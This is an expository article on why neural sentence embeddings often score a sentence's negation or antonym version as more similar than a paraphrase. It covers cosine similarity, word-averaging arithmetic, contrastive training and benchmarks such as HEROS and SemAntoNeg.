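# Negation, Antonyms and Lexical Overlap in Neural Sentence Embeddings

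## What a sentence embedding is and how similarity is measured

A sentence embedding is a list of a few hundred to several thousand numbers that represents a sentence. A neural network called a sentence encoder computes it. Search engines, duplicate filters and systems that fetch documents for a chatbot compare sentences by comparing their embeddings. Encoders are meant to give similar embeddings to sentences with similar meanings, but they often fail to do this with negation and opposites. Many encoders place a sentence closer to its negation than to a paraphrase that uses different words.

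*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares a paraphrase and a negation of the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". The paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", comes from a public dataset, and human raters put its similarity to the original at 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. Cao added the negation, which in its simplest form reads "Polar bear DNA may not help fight obesity". Eight of the nine encoders tested gave the negation a higher similarity to the original than they gave the paraphrase. For example, gte-base-en-v1.5 gave the paraphrase 0.82 and the negation 0.94, and bge-base-en-v1.5 gave them 0.88 and 0.96. The ninth encoder, multilingual-e5, gave both 0.95.

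### From words to one vector

An encoder first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. These vectors pass through the layers of a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. Each layer updates each token's vector using the vectors of other tokens, so "fight" has a different vector in a sentence about obesity than in one about boxing.

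A transformer outputs one vector per token, so longer sentences produce more vectors. Pooling turns them into a single vector of fixed length. The most common method is to average them. Another keeps only the vector of a special marker token that some models place at the start of the text. Encoders built on language models that process text from left to right often use the final token's vector, because it is the only one computed from the whole text. *CardioEmbed* (2025), an encoder for cardiology texts, uses this last method.

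Pooling alone does not produce good embeddings. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) pooled the output of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, without further training and compared the similarities with human ratings. Averaging gave a mean rank correlation of 0.55, and using the marker token gave 0.29. Averages of GloVe vectors, an older technique with one fixed vector per word, reached 0.61. After training on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another, the same BERT model reached 0.75.

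### Cosine similarity

The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The cosine of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, divided by the product of their lengths. For u = (1, 2, 2) and v = (2, 1, 2), the coordinate products are 2, 2 and 4, which sum to 8. Each vector has length √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3, so the cosine is 8/9, or about 0.89. Doubling every number in v would not change the cosine, because it depends only on the vectors' directions.

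A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles and −1 that they point in opposite directions. A sentence and its negation need not have a cosine of −1, because the formula does not tie opposite meanings to opposite directions. The cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, and the coordinates together reflect topic, grammar and style as well as whether the sentence affirms or denies. A sentence shares nearly all of these features with its negation.

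### Lexical overlap

Lexical overlap is the share of words that two texts have in common. Jaccard overlap, the simplest version, divides the number of distinct words in both texts by the number in either. The polar bear sentence has seven words. Its paraphrase has eight, of which five ("polar", "bear", "may", "fight", "obesity") are also in the original, so the overlap is 5/10, or 0.5. The negation keeps all seven and adds "not", so its overlap is 7/8, or 0.875. Word overlap alone therefore ranks the negation closer to the original than the paraphrase is, as most of Cao's encoders do.

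Another measure, edit distance (also called Levenshtein distance), counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. The negation here takes one edit and the paraphrase takes three. ROUGE, a family of scores from research on automatic summaries, counts shared words, shared word pairs or the words in the longest shared sequence.

As in the example, people usually negate a sentence by adding or swapping a word or two, but replace many words when they restate it. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, assembled a set of instructions to audit software that relies on cosine. Natural reversals of these instructions had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.72 with the originals, while full rewrites had an overlap of about 0.06. Standard test sets contain few high-overlap pairs. Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence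 Encoder Evaluation by HEROS*, measured a single-word ROUGE score of 56 out of 100 for the most widely used set of human similarity ratings. Their own dataset, HEROS, scores 93 and consists of minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in one controlled respect.

### Contrastive training

The geometry of most current encoders comes from contrastive training, which pulls the embeddings of matched texts together and pushes those of unmatched texts apart. *SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) gives a standard form. For each text in a batch of matched pairs, the procedure computes the cosine with its match and with the other texts in the batch, divides each cosine by a small constant called the temperature, and raises e to each result. The loss is the negative logarithm of the match's share of the total, so it approaches zero as that share approaches one.

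The other texts in a batch are mostly about something else, so training against them helps the encoder tell polar bears from football but does little to help it handle "not". Hard negatives, which are unmatched texts that closely resemble the matched one, partly address this. Gao and colleagues took theirs from NLI datasets, whose annotators had written, for each given sentence, one that must be true and one that must be false. They used the true one as the match and the false one as the hard negative. Adding the hard negatives raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.849 to 0.862.

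The general-purpose encoders that Chiang and colleagues tested were trained on 1.17 billion matched pairs from 32 datasets, including questions with their answers, duplicate questions, titles with abstracts, captions of the same picture and NLI pairs. The mix of pairs strongly affects how an encoder responds to negation, since a negated answer may still answer the question while NLI data would label it a contradiction. Many of these pairs also share a good deal of wording, which makes shared words a fair clue to a match. Gao and colleagues measured a word overlap of 60% in duplicate questions from the website Quora and 55% in a large set of machine-made paraphrases, against 39% in NLI entailment pairs.

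The training method has changed little since. *EmbeddingGemma* (2025) describes training on a query, a matching passage and an optional hard negative, with an extra loss term that spreads the embeddings out. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) uses three stages of contrastive training and adds hard negatives when training for retrieval.

### Bi-encoders and cross-encoders

A bi-encoder embeds two texts separately and then compares the vectors, while a cross-encoder takes both texts at once and outputs a score for the pair. The bi-encoder is preferred because it is faster. To find the closest pair among 10,000 sentences, a cross-encoder must process 49,995,000 pairs, which Reimers and Gurevych estimate takes BERT about 65 hours. A bi-encoder computes the 10,000 embeddings in about five seconds and compares them in a hundredth of a second.

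The disadvantage of a bi-encoder is that it has to compress each sentence without access to the other. A cross-encoder can compare the two word by word, which makes an added "not" easier to detect. When Reimers and Gurevych tested both designs on arguments about a topic absent from training, the cross-encoder reached a rank correlation of 0.57 with human judgments, compared with 0.51 for the bi-encoder. The gap was much smaller on an ordinary similarity benchmark.

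### Why a cosine of 0.9 means little without a baseline

In many models the vectors point in similar directions, within a narrow cone. Because of this property, called anisotropy, even unrelated texts have high cosine similarity. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found anisotropy in the word vectors of three language models. In the last layer of GPT-2, one of the three, the average cosine similarity between two random words was close to 1.

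Two vectors with opposite values in one coordinate can still have a high cosine if they share a large value in another. For example, (1, 0) and (−1, 0) point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1. Changing the second coordinate of both to 5 gives (1, 5) and (−1, 5), whose cosine is 24/26, or about 0.92, although their first coordinates are still opposite.

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured the average cosine of random sentence pairs in nineteen encoders. Chiang and colleagues correct for such a baseline by subtracting it from the cosine and dividing the result by one minus the baseline, so that an average unrelated pair scores 0 and an identical pair 1. Applying their formula to some of Parupudi's baselines shows how differently a raw 0.9 can read:

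| Encoder | Average cosine of random pairs | A raw 0.9 after correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | below the baseline |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.67 |
| BERT-base | 0.549 | 0.78 |
| BGE-large | 0.308 | 0.86 |
| all-mpnet-base | 0.016 | 0.90 |

Similarity scores also depend on the kind of text. *Exploring Semantic Stability Across Reviews in the Linux Kernel* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.910 for random pairs in its code-review data, and 0.990 for pairs of first and last versions with a real edit between them.

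High baseline similarities have more than one cause. In GPT-2, a single coordinate holds 41% of the variance, according to Parupudi. E5-large has no such dominant coordinate. In the model card on Hugging Face's *e5 large* page, its developers say that cosines typically fall between 0.7 and 1.0 and attribute this to the low temperature of 0.01 used in training. The arithmetic of the loss makes this plausible. At that temperature, a match whose cosine is 0.05 higher than that of a single unmatched text gets 99% of the softmax probability. At a temperature of 0.1, the same lead gives it 62%. Training can therefore nearly stop while unmatched texts still have high cosines. In the Hugging Face discussion *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, a user reports scores of 0.85 for "beautiful" and "wound" and 0.82 for "here" and a string of random letters. The reply is that only the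 order of the scores matters for search.

Correcting for anisotropy cannot reverse the polar bear result, in which the negation scored higher than the paraphrase. The correction shifts and stretches all of an encoder's scores in the same way, so their order stays the same. With Parupudi's figure for E5-large as a rough baseline, Cao's e5-large-v2 scores fall from 0.93 to 0.77 for the paraphrase and from 0.96 to 0.87 for the negation. Replacing cosine with another formula is also unlikely to help. Parupudi tried eighteen alternatives on standard similarity, paraphrase and inference datasets, and on encoders with well-spread embeddings the best of them improved the rank correlation by 0.001 on average.

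When only the order of scores matters, researchers often report AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If paraphrases are the positive cases and negations the negative ones, a score that ranks every negation above every paraphrase gives 0.

### Kinds of negation and opposites

English has several ways to reverse a statement. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, take four from a standard grammar:

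- Verbal negation attaches to the verb, as in "the plane is not flying".
- Absolute negation uses words such as "no", "nobody" and "never".
- Affixal negation uses a prefix or suffix such as "un-", "non-" or "-less".
- Lexical negation, or antonym substitution, replaces a word with its opposite, so that the flying plane becomes "grounded".

Negating a sentence or replacing a word with its antonym can leave most of the sentence intact. In a sentence of seven different words, adding "not" gives a Jaccard overlap of 0.875 with the original, and swapping one word for its antonym gives 0.75.

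Negations and antonyms do not all reverse meaning to the same degree. Two statements are contradictory if exactly one of them must be true, as with "the soup is hot" and "the soup is not hot". They are contrary if they cannot both be true but can both be false, as with "the soup is hot" and "the soup is cold". The soup may be lukewarm, so "not hot" does not mean "cold". Grammatical form does not determine which relation holds. "Illegal" is the contradictory of "legal", at least under a single body of law, while "unhappy" is only a contrary of "happy", since a person can be neither.

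In HEROS, replacing a word with its antonym sometimes has the same effect as negating it, and sometimes doesn't. One sentence calls something "illegal", and its altered versions use "legal" and "not illegal", which mean effectively the same thing. Another sentence says that something "boosted my self-esteem", and its altered versions use "lowered" and "did not boost". These differ in meaning, because self-esteem that was not boosted may have stayed the same. An encoder that scores "lowered" and "did not boost" differently may be reflecting that difference.

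Adding "not" does not always produce a contradiction. Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity, and it may not; both statements can be true because each asserts only a possibility. Cao's other example, "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white", is a clearer contradiction. The raters whose scores gave the 0.96 saw only the paraphrase, so there is no human score for the negated polar bear sentence.

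## Why averaging and learning from context predict high scores for opposites

There are three theoretical reasons to expect an encoder to score opposites as similar. First, words with opposite meanings occur in similar contexts, and models learn word vectors from contexts. Second, averaging many word vectors dilutes the effect of changing one of them. Third, contrastive training seldom penalises an encoder for confusing a sentence with its negation. Each reason has limits, and none makes a high score inevitable in a transformer.

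### Opposites occur in similar contexts

The distributional hypothesis holds that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. *Distributional Structure* (Harris, 1954) gave an early form of it. The paper defined a word's distribution as the sum of the environments it occurs in, and argued that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution". On this view, two words are synonyms if they occur in almost identical environments, apart mainly from sentences that contain both. "Oculist" and "eye-doctor", for example, fit the same gap in almost any sentence. "Lawyer" fits some of those gaps, but rarely the one in "I've had my eyes examined by the same oculist for twenty years".

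Skip-gram, a method for learning static word vectors, goes through a large body of text and adjusts each word's vector to be more like the vectors of words found within a few places of it and less like those of words drawn at random. Two words with the same neighbours therefore end up with similar vectors, whatever their meanings.

This causes trouble with opposites, because they usually have a lot in common. *Computing Lexical Contrast* (Mohammad, Dorr and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a giant and a dwarf, who both eat, walk and think, and differ most obviously in height. A writer can say most of the same things about either. An earlier paper, *Computing Word-Pair Antonymy* (Mohammad, Dorr and Hirst, 2008), describes antonyms as related in meaning but not similar. It reports that 1,000 antonym pairs had an average closeness of 0.30, measured by how far their contexts overlap, compared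 with 0.23 for random pairs.

The 2013 study added the more important comparison, with synonyms. It took 1,358 pairs of opposites from WordNet, a large lexical database, and matched each with a synonym pair that shared one of its words. For instance, it matched "agitation" and "calmness" with "agitation" and "ferment". On a standard measure of shared context, opposites averaged 0.064, synonyms 0.056 and random pairs 0.036. Opposites scored slightly higher than synonyms, but the 0.008 gap is only about an eighth of the standard deviation within either group. This suggests that shared context distinguishes both groups from random pairs but hardly distinguishes opposites from synonyms.

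The same reasoning applies to any words that can fill the same slot. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), which describes building a large graph of Turkish synonyms, notes that pairs such as "cat" and "dog" or "hot" and "cold" can look as similar as true synonyms.

### Where the contexts of opposites differ

Antonyms occur in similar but not identical contexts. Charles and Miller (1989), in *Contexts of antonymous adjectives*, had people sort sentences and phrases with an adjective missing, and found that the contexts of direct antonyms were easy to tell apart. They argued that people learn to associate antonyms because the two words so often occur in the same sentence. Justeson and Katz (1991), in *Co-occurrences of Antonymous Adjectives and Their Contexts*, tested this on 35 well-known pairs in a million words of English. The two words in a pair occurred in the same sentence more than 8.6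 times as often as expected by chance, and usually filled the same place in an otherwise repeated phrase.

This may explain why contexts that people can tell apart still give similar vectors. One of Justeson and Katz's examples includes "washing clean swatches with the dirty ones". A method that counts neighbours within five words on either side would include "washing", "swatches" and "with" for both "clean" and "dirty". A person reading the whole sentence knows which adjective belongs where, but counting neighbours loses most of that information.

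Some neighbouring words do distinguish a word from its antonym. *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction* (Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu, 2016) gives the example of "formal" and "informal". "Conception" occurs with "formal" and its synonyms, "rumor" with "informal" and its synonyms, and "issue" with both groups. *Uncovering Distributional Differences between Synonyms and Antonyms in a Word Space Model* (Scheible, Schulte im Walde and Springorum, 2013) had already shown that a model with suitable features can detect such differences.

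Nguyen and colleagues changed the skip-gram objective to use 363,309 synonym pairs and 38,423 antonym pairs from dictionaries, then tested how well cosine similarity told antonyms from synonyms. Ordinary skip-gram vectors carried a weak signal of opposition, with an AUROC of 0.64 for adjectives, 0.66 for nouns and 0.65 for verbs, where guessing would score 0.5. The new vectors scored 0.90, 0.72 and 0.81, but most of that improvement depends on a dictionary.

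Cosine may also miss information that the vectors hold. In *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, Luisto (2026) compared antonym and synonym pairs in several models, including two current OpenAI embedding models, and found that the cosines of the two groups had much the same distribution. Luisto also trained classifiers to tell the groups apart and tested them on pairs made of words absent from training. With vectors from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, a linear classifier was right 52% of the time and a small neural network 85%. These vectors therefore contain information about opposition, but it does not lie along one direction that all antonyms share.

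### Counter-fitting

If learning from context gives antonyms similar vectors, one remedy is to adjust the vectors after training. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) did this with GloVe vectors. Before the adjustment, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" included "cheaper" and "inexpensive", and the nearest neighbour of "east" was "west". Afterwards, the neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford".

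Counter-fitting adjusts all the vectors to minimise the sum of three costs:

- Each antonym pair adds its cosine to the cost if the cosine is above zero. Antonyms therefore move apart until they are at right angles.
- Each synonym pair adds one minus its cosine, which draws synonyms together.
- Each pair of words that were neighbours at the start adds a cost if the two drift further apart. This preserves what the vectors had learned from text.

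With 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs, the procedure takes less than two minutes on a laptop. Mrkšić and colleagues tested the result on SimLex-999, a set of 999 word pairs that people rated for similarity rather than association. The rank correlation with the ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.58. WordNet antonyms alone raised it to 0.52 and synonyms alone to 0.46, so confusion between opposites caused much of the original error. For a second set of vectors, which earlier training had already specialised for similarity, the correlation rose from 0.69 to 0.74.

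The practical gains were smaller. In a system that tracks what a user wants from a restaurant guide, replacing GloVe vectors with counter-fitted ones raised performance from 72.5 to 73.4. Which words count as opposites depends partly on the task. Here the team also treated "Chinese" and "Indian" as antonyms, because a diner who asks for one does not want the other. *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) introduced a successor method, ATTRACT-REPEL, which also considers how each pair of words relates to other words when it moves their vectors.

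Counter-fitting repairs single words, and the distributional account concerns them too. Truong and colleagues extend that account to sentences and use it to explain the high cosine between "I go to school" and "I do not go to school". But the second sentence adds two words rather than replacing a word with its antonym. Averaging can explain why the added words make so little difference, whereas the similarity of antonyms cannot.

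### The arithmetic of averaging

Suppose a fixed vector of length 1 represents each word in a sentence of n words, and the vectors of different words are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. The average of the vectors points in the same direction as their sum s, so we can use s to compute cosines. By Pythagoras, the length of s is √n.

Now add the word "not", with a vector t that is also of length 1 and at right angles to the rest. The new sum has length √(n + 1). The product s · (s + t) is n, because t contributes nothing to it. Hence

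cos(s, s + t) = n / (√n × √(n + 1)) = √(n / (n + 1))

For n = 9 this is √0.9, or 0.95.

Suppose one word in a ten-word sentence is replaced with an antonym that has a cosine of 0.6 with the old word and 0 with the other nine. The two sums of word vectors each have length √10, so the product of their lengths is 10. Each of the nine shared words contributes 1 to the dot product and the antonym contributes 0.6, so the cosine between the sums is (9 + 0.6)/10 = 0.96.

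A paraphrase of the same sentence might keep three words and replace seven with synonyms, each with a cosine of 0.6 to the word it replaces and 0 to the others. The paraphrase's cosine with the original is (3 + 7 × 0.6)/10 = 0.72. The calculation uses 0.6 for both synonyms and antonyms, based on the evidence that cosine barely distinguishes them.

The gap widens as the text gets longer, if the paraphrase always replaces 70% of the words:

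| Words in the original | "Not" added | One antonym | 70% synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.953 | 0.960 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.976 | 0.980 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.72 |

Better word vectors would not help much. Counter-fitting pushes antonyms toward a cosine of 0, but at that value the ten-word sentence and its antonym version still score 0.90. Even a cosine of −1, the lowest possible, would only reduce the score to 0.80, well above the paraphrase's. For the paraphrase to match the original antonym example, each of its seven synonyms would need a cosine of about 0.94 with the word it replaces.

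The predicted cosine depends mostly on shared words. If two sentences differ only by one added word, it equals the square root of their Jaccard overlap. The polar bear sentence and its negation have an overlap of 7/8, so their predicted cosine is 0.94.

The assumptions are crude, but relaxing them does not change the order of the scores. Real word vectors often share a common direction. If substituted words had a cosine of 0.6 with the words they replaced, and all other pairs of different words had a cosine of 0.3, the antonym version would score 0.99 and the paraphrase 0.92. Scores bunch near the top in the same way in anisotropic models. Word vectors also differ in length, and longer vectors count for more in the average. The vector for "not" would have to be about three times as long as the others for the negated ten-word sentence to fall to 0.72. Measured scores for averaged GloVe vectors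 provide a direct test of these predictions.

Averaging is simple and ignores word order, since a sum is the same in any order, but it was a strong method in 2019. Zhelezniak, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Correlations between Word Vector Sets*, report that averaged static vectors, compared by rank correlation instead of cosine, rivalled much more sophisticated systems on standard tests of sentence similarity. They also tried max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each coordinate. A similar dilution should occur there, because if no word tends to have larger values than the others, adding an eleventh word to a sentence changes only about one coordinate in eleven.

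### What contrastive training rewards

Contrastive training could in principle teach an encoder to separate a sentence from its negation. Whether it does so depends on the pairs.

Suppose one pair in a batch is the question "Is the bridge open to lorries?" and the answer "The bridge is not open to lorries", while the other texts are about soup, tax law and football. The encoder can find the right answer from the topic alone. If the answer has a cosine of 0.90 with the question and 1,000 unrelated texts each have a cosine of 0.10, then at a temperature of 0.05 the answer's share of the softmax total is 99.99% and the loss is about 0.0001. Even if the encoder gave the opposite answer, "The bridge is open to lorries", a cosine of 0.95, the loss would be no higher, because that sentence is not in the batch. Adding it as a hard negative would reduce the right answer's share to 27% and raise the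 loss to 1.3.

Training on question-answer pairs may even push opposites together, because it draws both affirming and denying answers towards their questions. If two opposite answers each have a cosine of 0.90 with the same question, each lies about 26 degrees from it, so the answers are at most 52 degrees apart and have a cosine of at least 0.62 with each other. If their cosines with the question are 0.95, that minimum rises to about 0.80. This is often useful in a search engine, since a reader wants the page that answers the question, whichever way the answer goes. It becomes a problem when someone uses the same score to decide whether two statements agree.

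The argument weakens as the training data include more contradictions, such as Gao and colleagues' hard negatives. Most large training mixtures contain both kinds of pair, so researchers can determine how a given encoder will treat negation only through experiments that vary the data, not from the form of the loss.

### Why a transformer can escape the arithmetic

The worked figures are exact only for static vectors, under the stated assumptions. They use the same vectors for the shared words in both sentences, but in a transformer, "not" can change the vector of every other token.

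Extending the arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose that adding "not" to a ten-word sentence rotates each of the ten original token vectors, so that each has a cosine of c with its original direction and stays at right angles to the others. The cosine between the two averages becomes c × √(10/11). With c = 0.75, a rotation of about 41 degrees, the negation scores 0.715, just below the paraphrase at 0.72. This arithmetic does not apply to encoders that use a marker token or the final token instead of an average.

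Retraining shows that a transformer can use this freedom. Truong and colleagues compared "Global warming is real" with two other sentences, using the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2. "Global warming is a hoax" scored 0.81, and "There is no doubt that global warming is real" scored 0.78. After further training with negated sentences as hard negatives, the same network scored them 0.39 and 0.85. The team chose this single example as an illustration, but it is enough to refute the claim that the architecture forces opposites to score high.

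Averaging does not always erase opposition either. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) gave the language model Llama 3.1 8B short prompts such as "Consider A and B together", with a pair of words in place of the letters. They averaged the token vectors at each layer and trained a linear classifier to label each pair as synonyms, antonyms, one of two kinds of broader and narrower term, or unrelated. The classifier identified 91% of antonym pairs on average across layers and 98% at the best layer, compared with 72% and 74% for synonyms. The test words did not occur in its training pairs. However, the model read both words together, which a cross-encoder does but a bi-encoder cannot.

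## Experiments that change one word in a sentence

Adding "not" to a sentence should barely change its embedding if the embedding is an average of word vectors. A transformer with the right training could change it a lot. Researchers test encoders on minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ by one word. The cosine similarity of a single pair is hard to interpret, because a sentence and its negation share a topic and should be fairly similar. Researchers therefore change the same sentence in several ways, some that keep the meaning and some that reverse it, and compare the scores.

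### Early triplet tests

*Exploring Semantic Properties of Sentence Embeddings* (Zhu, Li and de Melo, 2018) uses triplets such as "A rabbit is jumping over the fence", "A rabbit is hopping over the fence" and "A rabbit is not jumping over the fence". An encoder gets a triplet right if it places the original closer to the synonym version than to the negated version. Software made the changes, and people checked the results for grammar and meaning.

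Averaged GloVe vectors got 13% of the triplets right. Their average cosine with the original was 0.974 for the synonym versions and 0.988 for the negations. InferSent, a recurrent network trained on the Stanford NLI dataset, got 91% right, with average cosines of 0.947 for the synonym versions and 0.886 for the negations. SkipThought, another recurrent network, got 78% right although it was trained only to predict neighbouring sentences, so a network can become sensitive to "not" without training on labelled contradictions.

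A second test measured whether encoders treat two forms of negation as alike. The embeddings of "A girl is not cutting butter into two pieces" and "There is no girl cutting butter into two pieces" should be closer to each other than either is to that of the affirmative sentence. This was true in 86% of cases for InferSent, 23% for SkipThought and 2% for averaged GloVe vectors. SkipThought's embeddings seem to reflect the change in wording more than the negation that the two sentences share.

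### HEROS

Chiang and colleagues compared 60 encoders on HEROS. They took 1,000 sentences of 9 to 24 words from Reddit comments and picked one important verb or adjective in each. They then made six altered versions of every sentence:

- a synonym replaces the chosen word;
- an antonym replaces it;
- a random word replaces it, which BERT suggested for the gap and which is neither a synonym nor an antonym;
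- a misspelling replaces it;
- "not" negates the main verb;
- "not" negates the chosen word itself.

If the original sentence already contained the relevant "not", the team removed it. They chose the synonyms and antonyms by hand using four dictionaries, which took 72 hours. They left out questions because negating a question doesn't change what is being asked.

HEROS has no target scores, because how similar a sentence and its negation should be depends on the task. Instead, the dataset shows how an encoder ranks the changes. The table gives average cosines for some of the encoders, corrected for the similarity of random pairs. Mpnet is a transformer of about the same size as BERT-base.

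| Encoder and training | Synonym | Antonym | Random word | Negated main verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged | 0.861 | 0.831 | 0.833 | 0.988 |
| mpnet, questions and answers | 0.934 | 0.870 | 0.838 | 0.947 |
| mpnet, all 32 datasets | 0.923 | 0.831 | 0.819 | 0.897 |
| mpnet, paraphrases and NLI | 0.934 | 0.727 | 0.809 | 0.707 |
| SimCSE BERT-base, no labels | 0.906 | 0.828 | 0.832 | 0.915 |
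| SimCSE BERT-base, NLI | 0.940 | 0.783 | 0.839 | 0.778 |

The GloVe row can be checked against the arithmetic of averaging. HEROS sentences have about 14 tokens on average. If the word vectors in a 14-word sentence are equally long and at right angles to each other, adding "not" should give a cosine of 0.966 with the original sentence. Replacing a word with an antonym whose cosine with it is 0.6 should give 0.971. The measured negation score is higher than predicted, at 0.988, which would require the vector for "not" to be at most about 0.6 times as long as the others. Chiang and colleagues likewise conclude that negation words contribute very little to an average of GloVe vectors.

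The scores for swapped words are well below the prediction. Much of that gap probably comes from the baseline correction, which enlarges the differences between high cosines. Before correction, Zhu and colleagues measured 0.974 for synonyms, which is close to the prediction. Synonyms and antonyms differ by only 0.03, which roughly fits the theory's prediction that they score alike.

Results differ between the transformers. The mpnet encoder trained on questions and answers rates a negated sentence as more similar to the original than one with a synonym, and a misspelled word lowers the similarity score more than a negation does, to 0.879. The version trained on paraphrases and NLI has the same synonym score, but its negation score is 0.24 lower.

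The random-word column shows that the second encoder, trained on paraphrases and NLI, has learned something specific to opposites. Antonyms occur in similar contexts, so one would expect an antonym to change an embedding less than a random word does. This holds for the question-answering encoder, where similarity to the original sentence is 0.870 with an antonym and 0.838 with a random word. The order is reversed in the second encoder, with 0.727 for antonyms and 0.809 for random words. NLI training is a plausible explanation because its hard negatives are contradictions, whereas a random word often changes a sentence's meaning without contradicting the original.

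### The account based on training data

Chiang and colleagues attribute these differences to the training pairs. Training on question-answer pairs does little to teach an encoder to separate a sentence from its negation, and all seven encoders trained on such pairs scored main-verb negations above synonyms. Eight of the nine encoders trained on a paraphrase mix that includes NLI scored negations far below synonyms.

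The paraphrase mix also contains picture captions, duplicate questions and other material, so it cannot show that NLI made the difference. A better test is to compare versions of the same encoder with and without NLI training. Without labels, SimCSE trains on pairs made by encoding the same sentence twice with some of the network's units switched off at random, so both members of a pair always have the same words. The negation score of SimCSE BERT-base is 0.915 without NLI training and 0.778 with it. HEROS covers eight such pairs of encoders, built with four training methods, and in every pair the NLI-trained version has a negation score 0.10 to 0.23 lower and a higher synonym score. NLI training therefore changes the ranking, moving reversals away while keeping synonyms close, rather than only spreading all the embeddings out.

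The encoders trained on all 32 datasets saw NLI pairs but are still fairly insensitive to negation. Five of the ten rate a sentence with a negated main verb as more similar to the original than a sentence with a synonym, and eight do so when "not" is attached to the chosen word instead. Chiang and colleagues attribute this to NLI making up only 0.24% of the training data. That would be 2.8 million of the 1.17 billion pairs, but a standard contrastive version of the NLI data has only 275,000 examples, so the true share may be even smaller.

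HEROS also shows that the position of "not" slightly affects the similarity score. Almost every encoder gives a lower score when "not" negates the main verb than when it negates the chosen word. Chiang and colleagues infer that encoders capture the verb's place in the structure of the sentence. But the GloVe average, which doesn't depend on sentence structure, shows the same tendency, with 0.988 for the main verb and 0.992 for the chosen word. At least part of the difference must therefore come from the words each edit adds or removes. The gap is wider in the mpnet encoder trained on paraphrases and NLI, 0.707 against 0.741, so structure may account for the rest.

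### SemAntoNeg

HEROS reports averages over 1,000 sentences, so it does not show how often an encoder ranks a particular reversal too high. Vahtola, Creutz and Tiedemann (2022), in *It Is Not Easy To Detect Paraphrases*, counted an encoder's individual choices. Each item in their test, SemAntoNeg, has an input sentence and three options, and the encoder's choice is the option with the highest cosine similarity to the input. The correct option combines a negation with an antonym, so the two reversals cancel out.

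For the input "I'm guilty", the right answer is "I'm not innocent". The table compares the options by word overlap, counting "I'm" as one word, and by the cosine expected from averaging word vectors. The expected cosines assume that "guilty" and "innocent" have a cosine of 0.6.

| Option | Change | Jaccard overlap | Predicted cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| I'm not guilty | adds "not" | 0.67 | 0.82 |
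| I'm innocent | swaps in an antonym | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| I'm not innocent | does both | 0.25 | 0.65 |

The right answer ranks last on both measures. The same happens if the input is "I'm not innocent" and the right answer is "I'm guilty", because the right answer always differs from the input in two ways, while each wrong answer differs in only one. An encoder that compared sentences only by their shared words would therefore score 0%.

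An encoder that chose at random would score 33.3% on average, and with 3,152 items it would nearly always score between 30% and 36%. The most downloaded encoder in the Sentence-Transformers library at the time, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, scored 1.9%. If it had merely lacked information about the sentences' meaning, it would have scored close to 33%, so something must have biased it towards the wrong answers.

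The errors suggest that scores near zero come from a reliance on shared words. Vahtola and colleagues found that the paraphrase encoders with scores below chance mostly chose the option that only added or removed "not", which shares the most words with the input. The other low-scoring encoders showed a similar pattern. The score alone does not identify this cause, because an encoder could also score near zero if it represented "not" and the antonym without capturing that they cancel.

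The team tested 114 encoders, and their scores depended heavily on what the encoders had been trained to do:

- Fifteen encoders trained on NLI scored between 66.6% and 93.6%, with a large RoBERTa network at the top.
- Nine encoders whose training ended with human similarity ratings scored between 58.7% and 83.3%.
- Fifteen paraphrase encoders ranged from 0.03%, which is one item out of 3,152, to 79.9%.
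- Encoders trained on MS MARCO, a collection of web search queries and passages, scored between 0% and 4.3%.

For "I'm guilty", an NLI encoder has to place "I'm not innocent" closer than both "I'm not guilty" and "I'm innocent". A rule that "not" signals a contradiction would favour "I'm innocent", the only option without a "not", so an encoder could not have reached 93.6% with that rule.

Some of the remaining errors come from flaws in the dataset. Its antonyms were taken from WordNet, which lists "actual" as an opposite of "possible". This produces supposed paraphrases such as "No, that's actual" and "No, that's not possible". The best encoders all failed on the same 105 items, and 87 of those involve either this pair or the pair "the same" and "the other". These two pairs account for more than two fifths of the top encoder's roughly 200 errors.

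SemAntoNeg is narrow in other ways. It covers only "not" with an adjective, and "good" appears in more than 270 of the inputs. The sentences are very short, so a single word makes up a larger part of them than it would in ordinary prose. "Not bad" is weaker than "good", because something can be neither good nor bad. It is still closer in meaning to "good" than "bad" or "not good" is, so the choice remains fair.

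### Training data compared with architecture

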